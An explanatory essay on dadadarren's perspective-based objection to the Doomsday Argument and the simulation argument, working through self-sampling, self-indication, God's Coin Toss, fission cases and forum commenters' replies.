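# dadadarren's perspective-based objection to the Doomsday Argument

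## What does the Doomsday Argument say, and where does it treat you as a random sample?

The Doomsday Argument is a probabilistic argument about how many humans will ever live. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived it in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie later defended it at book length. They infer from a person's birth rank, or position in the order of all human births, that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think. dadadarren, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, denies that a birth rank can support any such inference. He treats being this particular person as a starting point of reasoning, much like an axiom. On his view, no random draw made you who you are, so your birth rank has no prior probability. He raises the same objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which concerns the chance that we live inside a computer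 simulation.

His case runs through one paper and a long series of posts. Many of them deal with "anthropic" reasoning, which means reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer. The main ones are:

- Probably 2017: *Perspective Reasoning's Counter to The Doomsday Argument*, his first reply to Carter and Leslie
- November 2018: *Perspective Reasoning and the Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, the paper, which also covers a related puzzle about a sleeper who loses her memory
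- 1 September 2020: *Anthropic Reasoning and Perspective-Based Arguments*
- 21 and 25 August 2021: *The Validity of Self-Locating Probabilities*, in two parts
- 26 October 2021: *Don't Use the "God's-Eye View" in Anthropic Problems*
- 7 March 2022: *The First-Person Perspective Is Not A Random Sample*
- 25 June 2023: *Why am I Me?*
- 26 January 2024: *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox*
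- 9 August 2024: *"Which Future Mind is Me?" Is a Question of Values*

### From an urn to the human race

*Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom 1996) introduces the argument with the usual analogy of two urns. One holds ten numbered balls and the other a million, and you do not know which is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn and it is number 7. You were far more likely to draw a 7 from the urn with ten balls, so if you initially gave each urn a 50% chance of being the left one, you should now be 99.999% sure that the left urn holds ten balls.

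Carter and Leslie ask you to reason about humanity in the same way. With round numbers the argument goes like this:

1. Take two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live. On Small the total is 200 billion, and on Large it is 200 trillion. Before you consider your birth rank, give each a probability of 1/2.
2. Treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live. If the total is N, each rank from 1 to N is equally likely to be yours, so any one rank has probability 1/N.
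3. Observe that your rank is about 100 billion, which both hypotheses allow.
4. Update by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence:

P(Small | rank) = (1/2 × 1/(2 × 10¹¹)) ÷ (1/2 × 1/(2 × 10¹¹) + 1/2 × 1/(2 × 10¹⁴)) = 1000/1001 ≈ 99.9%

Because the larger total is a thousand times the smaller, the odds are now a thousand to one in favor of the smaller. Even an optimist who began by giving Small only a 1% chance would end up giving it about 91%.

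Bostrom argues that your birth rank changes the probabilities because it is a thousand times more improbable on one hypothesis than on the other, not because the rank is improbable in itself. This is his reply to the objection that every rank is improbable if enough people live, so no particular rank can tell us much. Any rank up to 200 billion would give Small the same 99.9% probability, while a rank of 300 billion would have refuted it.

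That last possibility is the basis of a thought experiment Bostrom takes from Leslie. You are in an isolation chamber with amnesia, you don't know your birth rank, and you consider Small and Large equally likely. If you then learned that your rank was above 200 billion, you would be certain of Large. Learning the opposite must therefore raise the probability of Small, because evidence can support a hypothesis only if its absence would have counted against it. This proof requires only that, if Large is true, you have some chance of a rank above 200 billion. The exact figure of 1/N determines the size of the shift. Nobody learns their birth rank this way, but Bostrom replies that it doesn't matter when you got the evidence, only whether you have ever taken it fully into account.

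The 99.9% figure makes the step from the shift to a forecast look stronger than it is. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom* (2024), points out that there are more than two possible totals. He starts from a flat prior over every total from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ and updates on birth rank in the standard way. This makes the probability of a total k proportional to 1/k, for every k at least as large as your rank. Each small total is still more probable than each large one, but there are many more large ones. For example, a total of exactly 100 billion is about as probable as a total between 100 trillion and 100 trillion plus 1,000. On these assumptions, a person of rank 100 billion should assign only about a 0.3% chance to at least half of all humans having already lived.

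This makes the conclusion less alarming, but the update still shifts probability towards smaller totals just as strongly. Under the flat prior, totals in the hundreds of trillions were a thousand times as likely as totals in the hundreds of billions. After the update, the two ranges are equally likely. The result is optimistic because the prior was extremely optimistic.

Schwarz's other complaint is that we know much more about our situation than our birth rank. If a colony of bacteria has doubled every hour for days, nobody would forecast its future from the number of bacteria so far and ignore the growth. To avoid both problems, he imagines that we have built a device that will kill everyone if some unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and secure our survival for millions of years if it is odd. Here there really are two possibilities, and equal priors are reasonable. Yet the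 doomsday reasoning still makes us almost certain that the digit is even. If that is absurd, something other than the priors must be at fault.

### The assumption behind 1/N

The most obvious step to question is treating yourself as a random pick. In the urn case, someone draws a ball, and the probability of 1/N describes that physical act, but no one drew you from all past and future humans. Carter and Leslie's reasoning therefore needs a principle to replace the missing draw. Bostrom calls this principle the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. The reference class is the set of observers from which the imaginary draw is made.

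The choice of reference class can greatly change the answer. One commenter on *Perspective Reasoning's Counter to The Doomsday Argument* estimated that they were about the 90 billionth human, but about the 1,000th person to know of the Doomsday Argument. They therefore expected around 90 billion more humans and around 1,000 more people who know of the argument. The commenter saw no conflict, since each class may end at a different time. For example, humans could die out while other animals survive. Another commenter replied that "human", "life form" and "life form with some kind of thought process" give entirely different dooms, and that there is no clear way to choose between them.

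The first commenter has a fair point, because forecasts about different groups can all be true together. But the class also determines whether birth rank is evidence about the human total. Suppose the class contains only the first 100 billion humans. It then has the same number of members under Small and Large, so your rank is equally probable on both, and the 99.9% falls back to 50%. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom says that the SSA yields the argument "given that we use the universal reference class", which includes all observers.

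### God's Coin Toss

dadadarren tests the reasoning on a simpler case, God's Coin Toss, which he takes from the writer Katja Grace. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates 10 people, in rooms 1 to 10; on tails he creates 1,000 people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room or communicate with it. You wake up in one of the rooms and hear how the experiment works. How probable is heads? And how probable is it once you discover that your room is one of the first ten? The number of people created plays the part of the human total, and the room number plays the part of birth rank.

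Under the SSA, you learn nothing about the coin from waking up, since people would wake up either way, so the probability of heads stays at 50%. Then you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but if it landed tails, a random person among the 1,000 had only a 10 in 1,000 chance, or 1%, of being in those rooms. The probability of heads therefore rises to 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%, which is the same kind of shift that the Doomsday Argument makes.

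Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers who might have existed, so each hypothesis is weighted by the number of observers it contains. Tails produces a hundred times as many people as heads, so on waking you should put the probability of heads at 10/1,010, or about 1%. What you then learn about your room favours heads by a hundred to one, as before, and brings you back to 50%.

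| | Probability of heads on waking | Probability of heads once you know you are in rooms 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | about 99% |
| SIA | about 1% | 50% |

Before anyone tells you whether your room is one of the first ten, the probability that it is also differs, at 50.5% under the SSA and about 2% under the SIA. dadadarren assigns no probability to this and keeps the probability of heads at 50% throughout.

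Even under the SSA, the probability of heads can fall well below 99% if the world contains enough other observers. Bostrom makes this point in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* with a similar coin toss. Suppose another million people exist elsewhere however the coin lands, and the reference class includes them. A random draw from that class then lands in the first ten rooms with probability 10/1,000,010 on heads and 10/1,001,000 on tails. These probabilities are almost equal, so learning that you are in those rooms leaves heads at barely more than 50%. For the real Doomsday Argument, the people elsewhere would be extraterrestrials. Under the SSA, the argument is strong only if there are few of them or there is a reason to exclude them from the reference class.

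### How the SIA cancels the shift, and at what price

With the SIA, the cancellation doesn't require extraterrestrials. In the example of 200 billion humans (Small) and 200 trillion (Large), your existence now favours Large by a thousand to one, because Large contains a thousand times as many people. Your birth rank then favours Small by a thousand to one, which returns you to the fifty-fifty odds you started with. The cancellation is exact for any prior and any number of hypotheses, because the SIA multiplies the probability of a total N by N and the birth rank multiplies it by 1/N, for every total large enough to include you. Your rank only rules out totals smaller than itself.

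Olum's *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) defends this answer and credits Dieks with its principle, that you are much more likely to exist at all if your race is long-lived. The principle contradicts a premise of the amnesia chamber. Leslie's prisoner, who knows that she exists but not her rank, considers Small and Large equally likely. Under the SIA, she should already favor Large by a thousand to one, and learning her rank only corrects those odds.

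Bostrom describes an experiment in which the same balance comes about with real people. Experimenters put 303 sleeping subjects into four buildings, 100 in each of three buildings and three in the fourth, on its lowest three floors. They pick one building at random and wake everyone in it. Bostrom says that before a woken subject knows her floor, she should be 99% confident that she is in a 100-person building, since 300 of the 303 subjects are in one. When she learns that she is on the second floor, her confidence should drop to 75%, the share of buildings that hold 100 people. Doomsday-style reasoning would have lowered it to 8%. But the subjects who stay asleep are real people, and she could have been one of them. The SIA extends the weighting to people who are merely possible. Leslie does not accept that finding yourself alive favours the larger population when there is only one toss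 and no one else exists.

Bostrom's case of the Presumptuous Philosopher, also from *Anthropic Bias*, shows a consequence of that extension that is hard to accept. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. The first implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion trillion trillion. The evidence so far favours neither, and the physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary. We exist, she says, and the second theory has a trillion times as many observers, so it is already a trillion times more likely to be true. Even if they ran a test with a one-in-a-million chance of error and it favoured the first theory, she would still consider the second a million times more likely. She is weighting each theory by its number of observers, which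 is the same step that lowered the probability of heads from 50% to 1% when you woke up in God's Coin Toss, and that cancels the doomsday shift.

Some defenders of the SIA accept the philosopher's verdict, and others try to soften it. dadadarren rejects both the SIA and the SSA because they treat you as selected, the SSA from actual observers and the SIA from possible ones, when no such selection took place. In his first counter, he writes that even if there had been one, it would be "incredibly egocentric to assume you would be the chosen one".

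## Why does dadadarren say that "which person am I?" has no probability?

Behind the complaint that nobody selected you is a broader view, perspective-based reasoning, which dadadarren condensed into nine principles in September 2020. Four of them carry most of the weight against the Doomsday Argument:

1. Reasoning starts from a perspective, and every perspective has a centre. The location of the centre is a starting point, like an axiom. No event produces it and you cannot derive it from anything else.
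2. Indexicals, which are words like "I", "now" and "here", point to the centre. "I" refers to the agent there, "now" to the time and "here" to the place.
3. To me, then, I am unique without any description. To an impartial outsider, who has what he calls a god's-eye view, nobody is special. An outsider who singles out one person needs a reason, such as a random draw.
4. An argument must keep to one perspective from start to finish.

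His example for the first principle is Caesar asking "Why am I Caesar?" A historian could explain how Caesar came to exist and why he crossed the Rubicon, but that wouldn't explain why Caesar experiences the world as Caesar rather than as somebody else. dadadarren thinks the only answer is that it just feels so. His example for the fourth principle is that the angles of a triangle add up to 180° in Euclidean geometry, but you can't carry that result into elliptic geometry, which has different axioms.

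*Perspective Reasoning and the Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem* uses a thought experiment to show how much two perspectives can differ. Aliens have made a trillion clones of someone, so accurately that no human could find a difference, and put each one in an identical room. You wake up in one of the rooms, and a message on the wall asks whether you know which clone is you. In one sense you do, because you can point to yourself and say "this is me". But every other clone can truthfully say the same, and you have no description that would let an outsider find you. You could hold up six fingers, but another clone might be doing that too. A unique room number would identify you, but you would have to look it up, whereas you needed no information to know "this is me".

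The same words can therefore be clear to one person and useless to another. In *Sleeping Beauty Problem, Anthropic Principle and Perspective Reasoning*, dadadarren imagines that you receive an unsolicited message and ask who, out of everyone in the world, is texting you. The sender replies, "I'm texting you." This is true, and the sender knows who "I" refers to, but you still don't know who it is.

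dadadarren thinks "which person am I?" has no probability because assigning one would require combining two perspectives. From my own perspective, I am this person, so there is nothing to be uncertain about. An outside observer can list the candidates, but nothing in that perspective marks one of them as "I".

He accepts that a statement about who you are, such as "I am a man", can be meaningful and true in the ordinary way. He rejects "the probability of me being a man" when it means the chance of having come into the world as a man rather than as a woman, a chimpanzee or an alien. Likewise, you can discover that you are in room 7, but you had no earlier probability of being the person there.

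The objection doesn't depend on the more ambitious metaphysical claim in *Anthropics and Embedded Agency* that perspectives are more fundamental than objective reasoning. In the 2018 paper, readers can still believe in purely objective reasoning, as long as they don't mix it with first-person reasoning.

### God's Coin Toss from one perspective at a time

Suppose you wake up in God's Coin Toss, with 10 people on heads and 1,000 on tails, and then learn that your room is number 7.

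From the first-person perspective, you could never have found yourself absent, so you learn nothing about the coin from the fact that you exist. From your room number, you learn that God would have filled this room however the coin landed, but you still know nothing about what lies outside it. *Perspective Reasoning's Counter to The Doomsday Argument* concludes that you have no evidence about the number of people, and that the probability of heads stays at 50%.

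When you wake up, an outsider with a god's-eye view learns only that someone exists, which was already certain. When you read your room number, the outsider learns that someone is in room 7, which was also certain, so the probability of heads again stays at 50%.

On dadadarren's account, each of the two standard assumptions reaches a different answer by changing perspective partway:

- The SSA starts in the first person, where your existence is no news, and correctly gives 50% on waking. It changes to the god's-eye view when you learn that you are in the first ten rooms. The 1% chance of this on tails is the chance that an outsider, picking at random from 1,000 people, would pick one of those ten.
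- The SIA changes perspective as soon as you wake. It treats your existence as a matter of luck, which makes sense only from outside. But an outsider could say only that God created someone, and could not say that God created *you*.

Under the SIA, the probability does return to 50% once you know your room. The 2018 paper attributes this to a second illegitimate calculation that happens to cancel the first.

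You could resist this by giving the outsider a better description of yourself. Suppose everyone shuffles a deck of cards in their room, and you report that someone exists with the exact ordering you got. A particular ordering is about a hundred times as likely to turn up among 1,000 people as among 10, so your report seems to favour tails by a hundred to one, just as the SIA does. According to the paper, however, you picked out that ordering only because you had already seen it. If someone had written down an ordering beforehand and then found it in one of the rooms, that would be real evidence for tails. But anyone who shuffles a deck gets some ordering and can describe it afterwards.

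### Does Bayes' rule give 50%?

It is easy to read the answer of 50% as the result of a calculation. It isn't one, at least in the first person. Let *q* be the probability that you are in the first ten rooms if the coin landed tails. If it landed heads, you are certain to be in them. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

P(heads | first ten) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × *q*) = 1/(1 + *q*)

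The SSA sets *q* at 1/100, which produces the 99%. To get 50%, *q* would have to be 1, so that you were certain to be in the first ten rooms even though 990 of the 1,000 people are elsewhere. dadadarren says *q* is undefined, which makes 1/(1 + *q*) undefined too, so the rule gives neither 50% nor 99%.

On the parallel question in the Sleeping Beauty problem, dadadarren holds that the probabilities don't exist, so he sees no Bayesian update to perform. But being unable to use Bayes' rule to revise your belief about the coin doesn't mean you should leave that belief unchanged. To reach that conclusion, he also needs the separate claim that you learned nothing relevant to the coin.

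From the god's-eye view, that claim is correct. "Someone is in room 7" has a probability of 1 on heads and 1 on tails, and Bayes' rule does return 50%. The first-person version is harder to defend, because a different room number would have told you a great deal. If you had found yourself in room 500, you would know that the coin landed tails. Now try to average over what you might find before you look:

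P(heads) = P(first ten) × 50% + P(not first ten) × 0%

The left side is 50%, so the equation holds only if you were certain to be in the first ten rooms. Any lower probability contradicts his answer. He can therefore keep heads at 50% throughout only by denying that "I am in the first ten rooms" has a probability.

It also has the strange consequence that, before you look at your room number, you know your probability of heads will either stay at 50% or fall to zero. Leslie's amnesia chamber relied on the principle that if some possible evidence would lower a probability, other possible evidence must raise it. dadadarren can consistently answer that this principle requires you to assign probabilities to the possible room numbers, which he refuses to do. But he then has to say that you might be in room 500 and that finding this out would rule out heads, but that there is no degree to which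 you should expect it.

### Could you have been born earlier?

In *Why am I Me?* (June 2023), dadadarren argues that the Doomsday Argument's probability distribution over all 200 billion birth ranks has to describe which of those people is you, or as he puts it, from whose perspective you experience the world. He rejects a natural reading of the distribution, that you might have been born sooner or later than you were, because nobody could have been born more than a few months from their actual birthday. If your parents had conceived a child a year earlier, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different person, and the first humans had even less in common with you.

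Philosophers call a possible world "centred" when one person, at one time, is marked as its centre. The Doomsday Argument compares centred worlds that can contain the same people living the same lives and differ only in which person is marked, so no physical fact distinguishes them. *Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT* treats this as the defining feature of anthropic paradoxes, which use "I" or "today" in the question without attaching the word to a specific physical observer.

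One commenter replied that we can imagine other possible worlds in which we were born earlier. But then we have to explain why the earlier person would be you. A better reply is that the Doomsday Argument doesn't require that anyone could have been born at a different time. Leslie's prisoner with amnesia can be unsure of her birth rank without believing that she could have been a medieval peasant. The point about birthdays rules out one source for the probability, but the probability could still come from ordinary ignorance.

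A second commenter thought dadadarren had made assertions instead of an argument. The commenter picked two conscious beings more or less at random, a small bird seen on a morning walk and a farmer in a news photograph. We can ask whether each is typical, and may decide that they are in some respects but not in others, so the commenter wanted to know why we can't ask the same about ourselves. dadadarren answered that consciousness belongs to the first person. From my perspective I am "the" conscious being, and if I reason from the bird's perspective then the bird is, so there is no such thing as a typical conscious being.

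This doesn't answer the question very well. I can ask whether I am typical in height or income without settling anything about consciousness, and birth rank seems no different. But the commenter's examples don't justify the Doomsday Argument either. We judge whether a bird is typical by comparing it with other birds. To judge whether a birth rank of 100 billion is typical, we would have to know how many humans will ever live, which is what the argument is supposed to estimate. The examples show that the question makes sense, but not that I was equally likely to have any rank.

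In *Don't Use the "God's-Eye View" in Anthropic Problems*, dadadarren (2021) proposes that we start from the fact "I am this person, living in this time", which neither has nor needs a logical explanation. Aristotle might have wondered about humanity's future too, but he would have been answering a different question, with different evidence. Another objection, from the commenter JBlack, is that almost all reasoning depends on facts about oneself, including one's whole history of observations, so if none of those facts needs an explanation, nothing does.

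dadadarren had already given part of an answer in the discussion of his 2020 post, where dadadarren separates two questions about his parents' marriage. "Why do I find that they married?" has a trivial answer, since otherwise he wouldn't be here to ask. "Why did they marry?" calls for a causal explanation, and his existence doesn't supply one. So he can leave "why am I this person?" unexplained and still explain everything this person observes. JBlack's objection still has some force, though, because the datum includes the time at which I live as well as who I am. dadadarren needs a way to tell which facts about me belong to the starting point and which ones count as evidence. If my birth rank belongs to the starting point, it is not obvious why my room number, or what I read in yesterday's newspaper, doesn't.

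### The simulation argument

Bostrom's simulation argument, which he published in 2003 as *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, also moves from a fact about a group to a probability about "me". It concerns ancestor simulations, which are computer simulations of a civilization's past, detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious. Let *f* be the fraction of civilizations like ours that survive long enough to be able to run them, *g* the fraction of those that choose to, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. If a simulation contains about as many people as the history it copies, then:

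fraction of people in simulations = *fgN* ÷ (*fgN* + 1)

Suppose that one civilization in ten survives, one in a hundred of those is interested in running such simulations, and each interested civilization runs 99,000 of them. Then *fgN* = 99, so there are 99 simulated observers for every unsimulated one. Bostrom expects *N* could be far larger than 99,000. He therefore concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations reach that stage, almost none that do are interested in running the simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

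Bostrom holds that if you know that *x*% of observers with your kind of experience are in simulations, and you have no other information about whether you are, you should be *x*% confident that you are in one. If there are 99 simulated observers for every unsimulated one, you should be 99% confident. He supports this with a genetic analogy. If *x*% of people carry a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effects, and you haven't been tested for it, you should think it *x*% likely that you carry it.

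dadadarren objects only to this last step. In the example, 99% is the probability that a randomly chosen observer is simulated, and from the god's-eye view it is perfectly correct. "I" am not a randomly chosen observer. To turn the first probability into one about me, you have to treat all observers alike, as an outsider would, and then single me out, as only I can.

dadadarren's objection doesn't affect the three-way conclusion as long as it is about fractions. He can accept the third possibility, even if 99% of people like us are simulated. He rejects the more famous version of it, that *we* are almost certainly living in a simulation. Bostrom also warns that we can't expect our descendants to run vast numbers of ancestor simulations unless we believe that we are probably in one. On dadadarren's view, we can expect those simulations without assigning any probability to being in one.

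An early, weaker version of the perspective-based objection was that running simulations shouldn't make us more confident that we are simulated, because we know we are not inside the ones we run. But Bostrom never suggests that we live in our own simulations. If we ran some, we would learn that civilizations like ours do this, and another such civilization might be simulating us.

Bostrom insists that the simulation argument requires weaker assumptions than the Doomsday Argument. In their random sampling, Carter and Leslie ignore the fact that you know which century you live in. Bostrom's indifference principle applies only when you have no information about which group you belong to. Someone could therefore reject the Doomsday Argument for ignoring what we know about our place in history and still accept the simulation argument. dadadarren can't separate them in this way, because he objects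 to any probability that "I" am a certain member of a group, however little I know.

In the comments on the 2020 post, avturchin objected that if a randomly chosen observer is simulated, and I am a randomly chosen observer, then I must be simulated. The inference is valid, but dadadarren rejects its second premise. Another commenter, TAG, asked who was supposed to be choosing. avturchin answered that, in practice, assuming you are a randomly chosen observer makes a difference to what you should expect to observe.

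avturchin then offered an everyday case from Bostrom, the driver who finds that the next lane is moving faster. More cars are in the slow lane, so a driver is more likely to be in it, and this seems to be a harmless example of treating yourself as a random sample. dadadarren accepts the probability but explains it differently. Traffic distributes cars between lanes, and I am in the same position as the other drivers in that process. The process determines who belongs in the comparison, and it wouldn't matter if the other drivers were pigs. He would presumably accept Bostrom's genetic analogy for the same reason, since inheritance distributes genes. No comparable process took me and placed me among the simulated or the unsimulated.

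avturchin's other suggestion was to treat the rival theories of self-location as equally likely and average their answers. That works for the SSA and the SIA, which both produce numbers. dadadarren's view has no number to contribute to the average.

The commenter ike agreed with more of the objection. For ike, a probability is a guide to what you should expect to experience. On this view, the probability of being in a simulation is meaningless if the simulation is perfect, meaning that nobody inside could ever tell. But simulations might have glitches that the real world lacks, and then the probability helps you predict whether you will see one. Suppose you learn that every simulated observer, and nobody else, will see a message in the sky tomorrow. ike would have you estimate the probability that you will see the message. If 99% of observers will see it, that probability is 99% under Bostrom's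 principle.

dadadarren doesn't accept this dividing line. In his reply to ike he considers a person who may be an original or a clone, with the answer written on the back of a piece of paper right in front of them. They could turn it over at any moment. He still says there is no probability for what is on the other side, because nothing but the fact of which person they are determines what they will read. By the same reasoning, you could know that 99 out of 100 observers will see the message tomorrow and have no probability of seeing it yourself.

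## Is not knowing which person you are different from ordinary uncertainty?

In *The First-Person Perspective Is Not A Random Sample*, dadadarren (2022) uses two incubators to distinguish not knowing which person you are from not knowing how a tossed coin landed, though the two seem alike. The first incubator creates 100 people and then assigns them at random to rooms 1 to 100, so "I am in room 53" has a probability of 1%. The second creates one person in each room, and in that case the same sentence has no probability.

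In dadadarren's view, some probabilities about yourself are valid. Suppose you are one of ten people in a dark room, and someone hands out one white hat and nine black ones. The chance that yours is white is 10%, and it would still be 10% if the other nine people were mannequins. You are uncertain about which hat you got, but who you are is taken as given.

If rooms are assigned randomly, each of the 100 people has a 1% chance of getting room 53, so I can say my chance is 1% without knowing which of them I am. If the incubator instead creates each person in their room, the chance of being in room 53 is 100% for one person and 0% for the other 99. I can still get 1% by averaging over the 100 people, but only if I assume I have a 1% chance of being each of them, which dadadarren denies.

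### Splitting in two

His main example is fission. Tonight an alien splits you down the middle and completes each half by cloning the missing one. Two people wake up with your memories. L has your old left side and R has your old right side, but neither can tell which they are. Most people would put the probability of "I am L" at 1/2. dadadarren says it has no probability, and he supports this by imagining the experiment repeated. If you keep tossing a fair coin, your share of heads approaches 1/2, but if you go through fission every night, he sees no reason for the share of nights on which you were L to approach any particular number, because no process determines which copy you are.

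The copies as a group do behave like coin tosses. After 100 nights, about 96% of them would have been L on 40 to 60 nights. But to conclude that my own record is probably in that range, I would have to treat myself as a random copy. One copy has been L every night. dadadarren says that for that copy the unbroken run of L is "just who I am", whereas a hundred heads in a row would be a freak event.

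Repetition distinguishes coin tosses from fission only for someone who already thinks that a toss has a probability and "I am L" doesn't. A fair coin can also land heads a hundred times in a row, and we dismiss that possibility only because its probability is tiny. So the claim that my share of heads approaches 1/2 already assumes a probability for each toss. Someone who gives "I am L" a probability of 1/2 each night can derive the same convergence for fission.

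The commenter avturchin offered dadadarren a different argument, in which a black box turns one person into ten identical people. If the box makes every copy from the original, each person seems to have a 1/10 chance of being you. If it makes each new copy from the previous one, the chances seem to be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The ten people are the same either way, so we can't assign the probabilities without knowing how the box works. dadadarren welcomed this as a problem for his opponents, but he makes the stronger claim that "which one am I?" would have no probability even if we knew exactly how the box works.

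dadadarren accepts that his view is incompatible with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, a quantum coin toss has both outcomes, each in its own branch of the world, and the probability of heads is the probability that I am in the heads branch. Every quantum toss would then be a kind of fission, and much of what he calls ordinary chance would be uncertainty about which person I am.

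### Five incubators

Another commenter, benjamincosman, tried to connect the two incubators by a chain of five incubators. Each randomly generates 100 "character sheets", which contain the data needed to make a person, such as a genome.

1. The first incubator generates a sheet and creates that person in room 1, then does the same for room 2, and so on.
2. The second generates all the sheets before it creates anyone, then fills the rooms in the order of the list.
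3. The third also shuffles the list before it creates anyone.
4. The fourth creates the people in a waiting area, shuffles their sheets, and pushes each person into the room that their sheet has drawn.
5. The fifth also creates the people in a waiting area, but shuffles a list of the people themselves.

benjamincosman considered each incubator equivalent to the next in every relevant way. dadadarren replied that "I am in room 53" has no probability in the first two and a probability of 1% in the last two. The third depends on whether I can identify myself with a character sheet before I exist. If one sheet could produce two people, I can't, and the third incubator belongs with the first two. That is how he reads the case. But if each sheet corresponds to exactly one person, he sees no harm in saying 1%.

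That concession makes the shuffle unnecessary, because I can now identify myself by my sheet. The first incubator generates every sheet by the same random method, so if exactly one person has my genome, that person is equally likely to be in any of the 100 rooms. This gives a 1% probability for each room in a case where dadadarren says there is no probability. He could object, as he did with the shuffled decks of cards, that I chose the description after seeing it. With the cards, that choice created false evidence for a larger population, but here the population is fixed at 100 and every description gives the same 1%.

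This reasoning doesn't apply to the Doomsday Argument, because human genomes aren't generated independently and then assigned birth ranks. Nobody with my genome could have been among the first thousand humans, so a person of my description was never equally likely to have every rank.

### Coloured walls and painted numbers

In another exchange, a commenter whom dadadarren addresses as Jessica asked about a coin toss and coloured rooms. On heads, the experimenter puts you in a blue room. On tails, the experimenter clones you and puts one copy in a green room and the other in a red one. Before you see your room, how likely is each colour? dadadarren answered 1/2 for blue and 1/4 each for green and red. He then changed the case so that you know the original gets the green room on tails. In his view, blue stays at 1/2, but green and red no longer have probabilities, because asking whether your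 wall is green now amounts to asking whether you are the original.

Jessica thought this was inconsistent. In both versions, the question is about the colour of the wall in front of you, which you can check by looking. In both, the answer also depends on something only the experimenter knows, either how the coin landed or which copy is the original. She thought you could consistently allow every question about the wall's colour, including whether it is green or red, or exclude every question that requires reasoning about what another person has done. But if you exclude those questions, you can no longer assign a probability to the wall being blue, or even to a marble your friend has hidden in a box being red.

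dadadarren rejected both options. He can understand a coin toss, he said, without first picking himself out from a group by some objective difference. Uncertainty about the coin belongs entirely to the first person. Uncertainty about being the original requires him to see himself from outside, as one of two candidates.

His answers are mathematically consistent. You can give "green or red" a probability of 1/2 without giving one to green or to red alone. But suppose the experimenter has a fixed rule about where the original goes and hasn't told you what it is, and you give green a probability of 1/4. Oddly, you know beforehand that learning the rule will leave you without a probability for green, whether it sends the original to the green room or the red one.

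Jessica also asked about a version that recreates the Doomsday Argument. The experimenter fills the lower-numbered rooms first and paints the room's number and the total number of copies in each. You read the first number and ask what the second is likely to be. With the figures from God's Coin Toss, someone in room 7 who accepts the SSA should again be about 99% confident that the total is 10.

dadadarren referred her to his treatment of God's Coin Toss, which leaves both totals at 50%. This blocks the doomsday shift, but it treats two numbers on the same wall very differently. Before I look, the total has a probability because it reports the coin toss, while the room number has none because it tells me which person I am.

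### What your age and latitude predict

avturchin defended the Doomsday Argument by pointing out that similar reasoning works elsewhere. In the comments on *Perspective Reasoning’s Counter to The Doomsday Argument*, avturchin couldn't easily find a flaw in dadadarren's logic but rejected the conclusion, because facts about ourselves do predict totals. If your position in a range is random, there is a 50% chance that you are in the second half, and then the whole range is less than twice your position. So you can estimate a total by doubling your own position:

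- **Birth month:** Someone who doesn't know how many months there are in a year can double the number of their birth month. People born in any month from March to December get an answer within a factor of two of 12.
- **Age:** Someone several decades old can double their age to estimate a human lifetime.
- **Latitude:** At 50 degrees north you are about 5,600 kilometres from the equator. Doubling this gives 11,200 kilometres from equator to pole, and the true distance is about 10,000.

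Individuals can still be badly wrong. Someone in Quito, about 25 kilometres from the equator, would put the pole 50 kilometres away. Another commenter objected that you shouldn't assume you are halfway through your life if you have cancer and your house is on fire. They thought humanity was also in an unusual position, because it faces new existential threats and is on the verge of spreading into space.

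Birth rank resembles these cases in that, however many humans there turn out to be, about half of them will be right if they all guess that the total is less than twice their own rank. But we can test the rule for birth months by asking many people born in different months and checking their guesses against a calendar. Everyone alive today has a birth rank of around 100 billion, so we would all make nearly the same guess and be right or wrong together. If humanity eventually numbers 200 trillion, every guess so far has been far too low. Asking more people can't reveal this, and we have no finished human histories on which to test the rule.

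dadadarren can explain the successes as he explained the driver in the slow lane, by pointing to the processes that spread births over the year and people over the globe. Birth months still cause him some trouble. He argues that nobody could have been born more than a few months from their actual birthday, so even being born in March and not September is partly a matter of which person I am. If he nevertheless allows a probability for my birth month, he needs to explain why the spread of births over a year provides one and the spread of births over history doesn't.

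### Bets on being L

A disagreement about whether a probability exists might show up in what people do, so benjamincosman proposed two games. In the first, you have gone through fission once. You can say "I am L" and receive $1,000 if you are right, or say "I am not L" and receive $999 if you are right. In the second, you have gone through fission twice, which makes four copies, LL, LR, RL and RR, and the same payments apply to "I am LR" and "I am not LR". If each copy is equally likely to be you, the expected payments are:

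| | "I am…" | "I am not…" |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, betting on L | 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 | 0.5 × $999 = $499.50 |
| Four copies, betting on LR | 0.25 × $1,000 = $250 | 0.75 × $999 = $749.25 |

benjamincosman would therefore claim to be L when there are two copies, but deny being LR when there are four. dadadarren agreed that this is how to maximise the copies' combined winnings. If all four copies say "I am not LR", they receive $2,997 between them, compared with $1,000 if they all say "I am LR". But he saw no reason why it should be best for *me*. Pressed on what he would actually say, he chose "I am L" and "I am LR", because always giving the positive answer saves effort, and he challenged benjamincosman to explain why that was wrong. He suspected that the other answer attracts us because we naturally want people like ourselves to do well at the expense of the person offering the bet.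 benjamincosman accepted that a different goal could slip in this way, and that the games were less useful than they had seemed.

avturchin worried that this would make all planning impossible, since we can't say which future person will be "me". dadadarren answered that planning is unaffected when a choice affects all my future selves alike. It is only when their interests conflict, as they do in these games, that he thinks a selfish choice has no rational basis.

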